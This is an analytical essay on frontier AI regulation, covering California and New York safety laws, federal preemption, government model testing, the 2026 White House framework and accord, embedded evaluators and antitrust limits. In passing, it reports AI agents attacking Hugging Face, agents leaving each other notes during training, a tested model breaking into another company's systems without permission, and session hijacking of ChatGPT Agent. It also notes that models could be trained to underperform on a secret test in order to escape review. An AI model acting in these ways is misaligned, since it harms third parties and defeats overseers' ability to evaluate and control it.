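California's legislators started with a much tougher bill than they ended up with. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 with the support of AI safety groups. Its final version covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage.

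Anthropic refused to support the original version of the bill and sent a list of changes in July. That version required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a disaster. It also created a new state agency, made lying to the agency a crime, and let the attorney general seek penalties for a poor safety plan before anyone had been hurt. In August, legislators dropped the agency and the criminal penalty, replaced "assurance" with "care", and limited fines mainly to cases where harm had happened or was imminent.

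Some of these changes made the bill more accurate. No developer could honestly give an assurance about a model whose abilities it was still discovering, while courts have long experience deciding whether someone took reasonable care. But allowing fines only after harm had occurred made the bill much less useful against catastrophes, since a bankrupt company can't pay for the damage.

Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle such risks. Musk supported it, although his own company would have had to comply.

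Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. That objection is reasonable, but it doesn't fit well with the law he signed exactly a year later, which applies to models above the same computing threshold and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It required much less of those companies than the vetoed bill had, which suggests that he was more concerned about the burden on developers than about the focus on large models.

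### What the second bill kept

After the veto, Newsom set up a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 and had founded an AI company. The group's final report, published in June 2025, nevertheless recommended public disclosure, outside assessment, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. It did not endorse a particular bill.

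Wiener built SB 53 around those recommendations. New York's legislators passed a separate bill, the RAISE Act, that same June.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main safety duty | Take reasonable care to prevent disasters | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None | None |
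| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| New whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on the most serious risks | None |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

Dropping the duty of care was the most important change from SB 1047 to SB 53. SB 1047 would have let a court decide whether a developer's precautions were good enough, while SB 53 lets it decide whether the developer followed its own framework. A company that commits to little in its framework therefore faces little legal risk.

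Fines fell just as sharply from SB 1047 to SB 53. For a model whose computing cost $1 billion, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. In Europe, a company with annual revenue equivalent to $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million.

A version of SB 53 from the summer of 2025 would have required annual audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed the requirement in September, shortly before the final vote. Anthropic endorsed the bill that month. In August, OpenAI had asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European code or an agreement with the federal government.

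California gained some things in exchange, the most important being that SB 53 became law. The law requires developers to publish a report whenever they release a new frontier model and bars them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which the European rules may not cover.

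### New York follows California

New York's RAISE Act originally included a direct ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which neither SB 53 nor the European code contains. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after its sponsors agreed to replace much of it with California's wording. The revision removed the ban and cut the fines by 90%. New York kept its 72-hour deadline and added an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

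Using a shared text is justifiable, because a company that must meet two different sets of rules may spend money on lawyers that it could have spent on safety. This explains why the two laws ended up alike, but not why New York moved to California's standard rather than the reverse. Technology companies had lobbied hard for changes to New York's bill, and Leading the Future was already targeting its sponsor, Alex Bores. The governor's private reasons are unknown.

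### Trying to use the state laws

In February 2026, the Midas Project made an early attempt to use California's SB 53, complaining that OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex had broken the law. OpenAI denied this.

Only the attorney general can seek fines under SB 53, so The Midas Project could not take OpenAI to court itself. The attorney general's office doesn't usually confirm investigations, so it is unclear whether it took up the complaint. A court would first have to decide whether an ambiguous promise means what the company says it meant, and its decision would matter to every developer with a vaguely worded framework.

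Under SB 53, employees can sue if a developer punishes them for raising concerns, but the law covers only staff who handle the most serious safety risks, and only when they report a danger to the authorities, their managers or a colleague with the power to investigate. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR. Because METR is not one of those recipients, SB 53 may not have protected those conversations, even if his account is right.

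The law's definition of an incident is narrow as well. A developer must report a loss of control if it causes death or injury, and the attack on Hugging Face caused neither. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer in ways that greatly increase the risk of catastrophe, but lawyers could disagree about whether it required OpenAI to report the attack. Euractiv reported that OpenAI did notify the EU of the attack under the AI Act.

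New York has nothing to enforce yet, because the amended duties apply only from January 2027.

### The federal push to override the states

Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, could end this experiment before anyone knows how well it works. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried and failed to attach a ban to a defence bill that winter.

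In an executive order in December 2025, President Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. A judge would have to rule that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, or Congress would have to act.

Supporters of preemption reasonably argue that separate state rules are inefficient, since developers sell the same model in every state and fifty different reporting forms would help nobody. This argument is weaker while the two main state laws are nearly identical and Congress has passed nothing to replace them. Preemption now would remove the only American laws written specifically for frontier safety.

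Developers disagree about this. Anthropic says it supported the state transparency laws, and it wants any preemption to be "surgical", leaving subjects such as child safety to the states. It endorsed SB 53, but less than a year later it says transparency alone is no longer enough. The company may have changed its mind as models improved, or it may have accepted a weaker bill than it wanted because nothing stronger could pass.

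On 3 September 2026, the lawmakers behind the state measures issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). The House was already considering the FRONTIER Act, which would override those measures.

### What developers' involvement changed

There is little evidence that developers made the rules more accurate. The clearest example is California's change from "assurance" to "care." Walker praised the changes to the European code, but he was speaking for a company that had asked for changes. Developers probably corrected technical mistakes in the private workshops, but without minutes nobody can identify one or say what the rule would otherwise have been.

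The drafts show that duties became weaker, but the reasons partly have to be inferred. The evidence of developers' influence is strongest for the August 2024 amendments to SB 1047, which followed Anthropic's letter closely. It is weaker for the vetoes and last-minute deals, where governors had other advisers and concerns, and for the European change on discrimination, which has a plausible legal explanation.

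It is hardest to judge whether involvement made companies more willing to comply. Most leading Western developers signed the European code, and some might have refused a stricter one. But Meta took part and still refused to sign, and large signatories were slow to hand over information until the AI Office could punish them. In California, the big developers had safety frameworks before the law required them, so the frameworks are little evidence that involvement increased compliance.

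The two processes gave developers different kinds of leverage. The European code is voluntary and would have little effect if no companies signed it, so the experts drafting it had a reason to keep developers satisfied. A civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" without the companies. California's law binds companies whether or not they agree to it, so in California developers concentrated on stopping the bill or persuading the governor.

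Europe gave developers closer access to the people writing the text than California did, yet it ended up with outside evaluation and much larger fines, both of which California gave up. One likely reason is that European legislators had set the basic duties and penalties before work on the code began. Developers had also lobbied over the Act, and Corporate Europe Observatory says they badly weakened it in 2023. But by the time they met with the experts drafting the code, the duty to assess risks was settled and they could only negotiate how to do it. In California, everything was still undecided, including whether there would be a law.

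## Government testing and the White House agreements of 2026

The European code of practice is backed by law. The US federal government has no law on frontier AI, so in 2026 it made voluntary agreements with developers. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also needs developers' consent to test their models.

Officials and companies call these arrangements tests, reviews or audits. The labels matter less than who gets access to the model, who publishes the findings, who can stop a release and who pays.

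| Arrangement | Who gets access | Who publishes | Who can stop a release | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by government institutes | Government scientists | The institute and the developer, each choosing what to release | The developer | Taxpayers |
| The August framework | Federal officials from several agencies | Nobody has to, and the terms are confidential | The developer, though officials have other legal powers | Taxpayers |
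| The September accord | An auditor the company hires | The auditor reports to the company's board | The company | The company |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Outsiders with employee-like access | The evaluators are supposed to report incidents | Anthropic | Unsettled; METR took no fee for its review at OpenAI |

### What happens in a government test

AISI's American counterpart is CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. The British and American institutes published their first joint test that November, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They examined its biological knowledge, its skill at hacking and writing software, and how well its safeguards withstood attempts to get round them.

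The developer usually gives testers remote access to a nearly finished model and keeps the weights on its own computers. Ideally, testers get one version without safeguards, to measure the model's full abilities, and one with safeguards, to see how hard it would be for a criminal to use those abilities. They give their findings to the developer, which decides whether to fix the problem, delay the model or release it anyway, since neither institute can forbid a release.

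These tests have led to repairs. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes two security flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser for its user. OpenAI's engineers had thought existing protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. CAISI showed that an attacker could bypass those protections about half the time and take control of the agent's session. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

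AISI meanwhile attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. For these tests, OpenAI had shared versions of its systems with some protections removed, internal policy guidance and the reasoning of its monitoring models. Anthropic gave the institutes similar access. It says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that one weakness the institutes found led it to restructure its safeguards rather than patch them.

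Both accounts come from the companies, which had a strong incentive to publicise flaws they had already fixed. The accounts are still good evidence that government testers can find flaws a developer's own staff have missed or dismissed. But a one-day repair is easy to make, so these cases don't show what a developer would do if an institute found a flaw that took six months to fix.

The public often learns the results late. The joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared four weeks after the model went on sale, and AISI published its hacking results for GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December, when customers already had the model. OpenAI may have known those results earlier, but a hospital deciding how urgently to repair its network did not.

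Outside testing also carries risks. AISI's July test let agents reach real people, and a private evaluator had a similar accident. In August, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) described a report that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company's systems and changed them without permission. Irregular, the firm running the test, had misconfigured it, which gave the model internet access. Outside evaluators therefore need security rules as strict as the developer's.

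### The June order

*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that in late May 2026 the White House invited leading AI executives to watch the president sign an order on frontier models, then abruptly postponed the signing. President Trump signed a nearly identical version on 2 June. It shortened the time the government can have with a model, a change that mattered a good deal to developers. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The signed order allows up to 30 days.

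Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), officials first build a classified test of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may offer such a model to the government for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners", which the government helps choose. A power company or a bank, for instance, could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in its network before criminals get access to the same tool.

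The 30 days therefore come before the partners' early access, which comes before public release, so a public launch could be more than a month away when the review begins. Coverage depends only on hacking ability, so a model that was unusually good at helping people make a biological virus but mediocre at hacking might never qualify.

The order expressly rules out any mandatory licence or approval. But ten days later, the government took action under export controls, the laws that restrict sales of sensitive technology to foreigners, because it was concerned about what Anthropic's latest models could do in cyberattacks. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) describes the episode and says that by 15 June Politico was reporting that officials might soon modify the action.

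This makes it harder to say who can stop a release. The June order doesn't let any official block a model, but a developer that has seen the government restrict a rival's models may not feel free to decline a voluntary review. That pressure could make developers more careful, but they have to guess what officials will object to because nobody has published a standard.

BBB National Programs, a nonprofit that runs self-regulation schemes for other industries, distinguishes review from accountability. In a review, the government and a company exchange information. Accountability also requires someone to compare the company's conduct with a known standard. The nonprofit favors more independent self-regulation, which is its own line of work, but the distinction holds no matter who does the checking.

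### The confidential framework

On 4 August, officials presented the finished framework at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. They did not plan to publish it. Outsiders know about it through people who attended or heard about the meeting. One of these sources told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework.

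According to these accounts, the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, though Nolan's source said officials had not clearly defined either phrase. Developers submit a model as close to launch as possible, and officials from several agencies review it. Testing this late shows more accurately what customers will get, but it leaves the developer less time to fix any problems the reviewers find.

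During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access, and the developer's staff may have only limited use of it. This could be one of the framework's more valuable features, because rules about public release don't control how a company uses a model internally, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face included an unreleased model. However, the protection lasts a month at most and applies only to models that developers submit.

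Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework, as *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported. The June order did not require this, since its definition depends on what a model can do rather than on how the developer distributes it. The exemption covers the models that are hardest to control after release, including those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Chinese developers might have refused to take part anyway, but American open-weight developers might have agreed.

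Smaller companies that work with open models were unhappy to be left out of the review, although the exemption spares them a month's delay. They did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. Buyers may prefer a model that the government has reviewed, which would put companies that cannot enter the review at a disadvantage. Stan (2026) made a similar argument in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noting that the companies that had read the rules were the big ones.

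Critics of the framework objected to its secrecy but disagreed about almost everything else. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted a civilian agency in charge whose work outsiders could see and question. Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that the process could influence how companies develop advanced AI even while its details stayed confidential.

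On 9 September, 28 organisations asked the president to publish the framework, in a letter released by ARI (2026). The signatories included Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government, and Public Citizen, which usually campaigns for stricter regulation. They argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture" and that Congress needed to see the framework before writing a law of its own. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts. The framework was still unpublished the next day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

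The letter's compromise seems right. The questions in the classified hacking test should stay secret, because a developer that knew them could train a model to do badly on them and escape review. No similar reason for secrecy applies to who conducts the review, how long it lasts or what happens after a bad result.

### The September accord

The president and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI.) The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. The White House also called the plan the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It has four layers, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, set out in detail:

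- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in training and in use. They cover biological, chemical and cyber risks, and should keep models from hacking into systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that repairs happen.

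Large companies check their accounts in much the same way. Staff follow financial controls, internal auditors test those controls, an accounting firm examines the results and a board committee oversees the process. But the law requires listed companies to have the outside audit, a regulator inspects the accounting firms, and investors can read the auditor's opinion. The accord creates no new legal requirements and has no penalties, though it says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" later.

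President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and defended it partly by arguing that outsiders would struggle to inspect such complex models. He also expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to catch people who misused the models, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had made an earlier congressional report obsolete and that consensus was hard to reach.

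Johnson's point about speed is a fair argument against writing technical detail into a statute. The president's argument about complexity is weaker, because CAISI and AISI have both found flaws that developers overlooked. The same argument would also apply to the accord's own outside auditors. Policing criminal misuse is necessary, but it doesn't cover cases like the attack on Hugging Face, where no criminal was directing the agents.

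*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian think tank the Cato Institute, called the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but said that other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom that innovation needs.

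His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" and pointed to the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had previously committed to them. That criticism applies less to xAI, which got an F in the Future of Life Institute's July index and could improve a lot just by doing what the accord describes.

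Even the people who welcomed the accord disagreed about its purpose. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". Mark Zuckerberg, who opposes review before release, also described it as a start.

### What the signatories have done since

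The accord set no dates, so companies had no deadlines to meet for two months. A White House task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The task force has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle rapid progress in AI.

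On 3 December, the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

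Setting dates is an improvement because it makes it possible to catch a company that does nothing. But companies will hire their auditors a month before their own standards are due, so each company can choose its auditor and then write the standards it will be audited against. Even the factories in Gujarat had a legal limit to meet. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

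The task force could fix much of this without a new law by asking the companies to pay into a common fund, assigning the auditors itself and publishing a summary of each audit. Companies might refuse, but they would have to do so openly.

Developers have meanwhile kept making other promises. On 4 December, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had signed ten principles for "responsible development". The Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, drafted the principles after King Charles held a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland.

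### Evaluators who work inside the company

The embedded evaluators that Amodei promised in September are supposed to be at Anthropic all the time, unlike an auditor who visits once a year and sees what the company has prepared. They are meant to check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product. Amodei named METR as an example of a suitable organisation and made the promise without waiting for Anthropic's rivals to agree.

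Access to training is the main advantage an evaluator inside the company has over AISI or CAISI. Government testers who received a finished OpenAI model in July would have had no reason to know about the notes its agents had left for one another during training in May. An inside evaluator might have seen them, or at least heard about them from the team that did.

Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent. American regulators keep examiners at the largest banks all year. The examiners have a legal right to see the banks' records, and their agencies can order changes or impose fines. One of those agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), covers its costs with compulsory fees from the banks it supervises, so a bank cannot withdraw the money when it dislikes a finding.

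Bank supervision has a mixed record even with those powers. In 2009, after the financial crisis, David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, reviewed supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. He found that examiners were too deferential to the banks and that staff were afraid to speak up. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades run from London, although government examiners were working in its offices. A Senate investigation found that the bank had not given the OCC important information about those trades.

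Anthropic's evaluators have less power than bank examiners do. The company invited them and can end the arrangement, and they cannot stop a release. They can still embarrass Anthropic if they are free to publish, so their contract should let them speak publicly without the company's approval, except about genuine security secrets. It should also require the company to explain publicly why it has dismissed an evaluator. Rotating evaluators every year or two would reduce the deference Beim described, but they would leave just as they had learned how the company works.

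### Why competition law gets in the way

A company can accept embedded evaluators on its own, but the next step Amodei proposed would require developers in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of progress. He acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging". The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American competition law, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

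Suppose three developers agreed to delay their next models by six months. Each could keep charging $20 a month for its old model without fearing that a rival would offer a better one. The delay might prevent a disaster, but subscribers would pay the same price for a worse product. Courts can't easily tell a sincere safety pact from an ordinary cartel, because in both cases rivals promise each other to sell less or to release products later.

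Regulators and courts have good reasons to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing to hold back the development of equipment that reduced smog. The companies settled without admitting it. In 1978 an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court, arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous and said that such arguments belonged in Congress.

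On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for an AI slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers will have to show that the companies made an agreement, because executives can express the same opinion, even on the same day, without making one. OpenAI has also released two models since August, which is hard to reconcile with an agreement to hold models back.

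Even a weak case can change companies' behaviour, because a company that loses a private competition suit normally pays three times the damage it caused. A cautious lawyer might tell executives to stop discussing the speed of development with rivals.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies hold safety talks. Altman replied that safety work need not wait for a waiver, which is true of much of it. Each company can pause, hire evaluators or publish its research on its own. Rivals can usually share information about a security flaw, and may jointly ask Congress for a law that slows all of them. A waiver matters mainly for a mutual promise in which each developer slows down because the others will too. Judging by the racing models, that is the most valuable promise they could make.

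The US Chamber of Commerce surveyed competition lawyers and economists for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most respondents opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. With guidance, companies would know which conversations the government considers harmless, but subscribers could still sue because a regulator's opinion does not bind private plaintiffs.

The White House accord doesn't protect companies from antitrust law either. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, but the Supreme Court held in 1940 that informal approval from officials does not make an unlawful agreement legal. Standards for testing or security are probably lawful. If the companies also agreed at these meetings to limit how fast they release models, they would need Congress to pass an antitrust exemption. Congress could limit the exemption to agreements that a public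 agency had approved and published.

### Utah's pilot

Utah is a small example of a state that relaxes its supervision of an AI system only as the system proves reliable. Under a 2024 law, the state can sign an agreement with a company to suspend particular rules for a limited time while the company tries out an AI product. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in which its AI issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), in Becker's Hospital Review. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

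| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards |
| After that | Checks a sample every week |

If none of the first 100 patients suffers a particular kind of error, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 patients without one, the upper limit falls to about 0.6%. Testing on this scale is reasonable for acne cream, where the likely harm is a rash that clears up when the patient stops using the cream. But Utah already lets another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions, and a mistake with some of those could do much more harm.

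The pilot's rules on access and the power to stop are clearer than those in the White House accord. Physicians see every early decision and can refuse a prescription before it reaches the patient, and the state can withdraw its permission. But if Nolla chooses and pays the physicians, they have some reason to approve what its system recommends, so the state should recheck a few of their decisions itself. Publishing the number of errors at each stage would let other states judge whether 100 and 500 were sensible points to loosen the checks.

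A frontier developer could copy the stages by first releasing a new model to a few hundred vetted customers. That would reveal common failures, such as bad medical advice, much better than rare ones. A fault that appears once in a million conversations would probably not show up. If the developer then published the weights, no regulator could return the model to the earlier stage.
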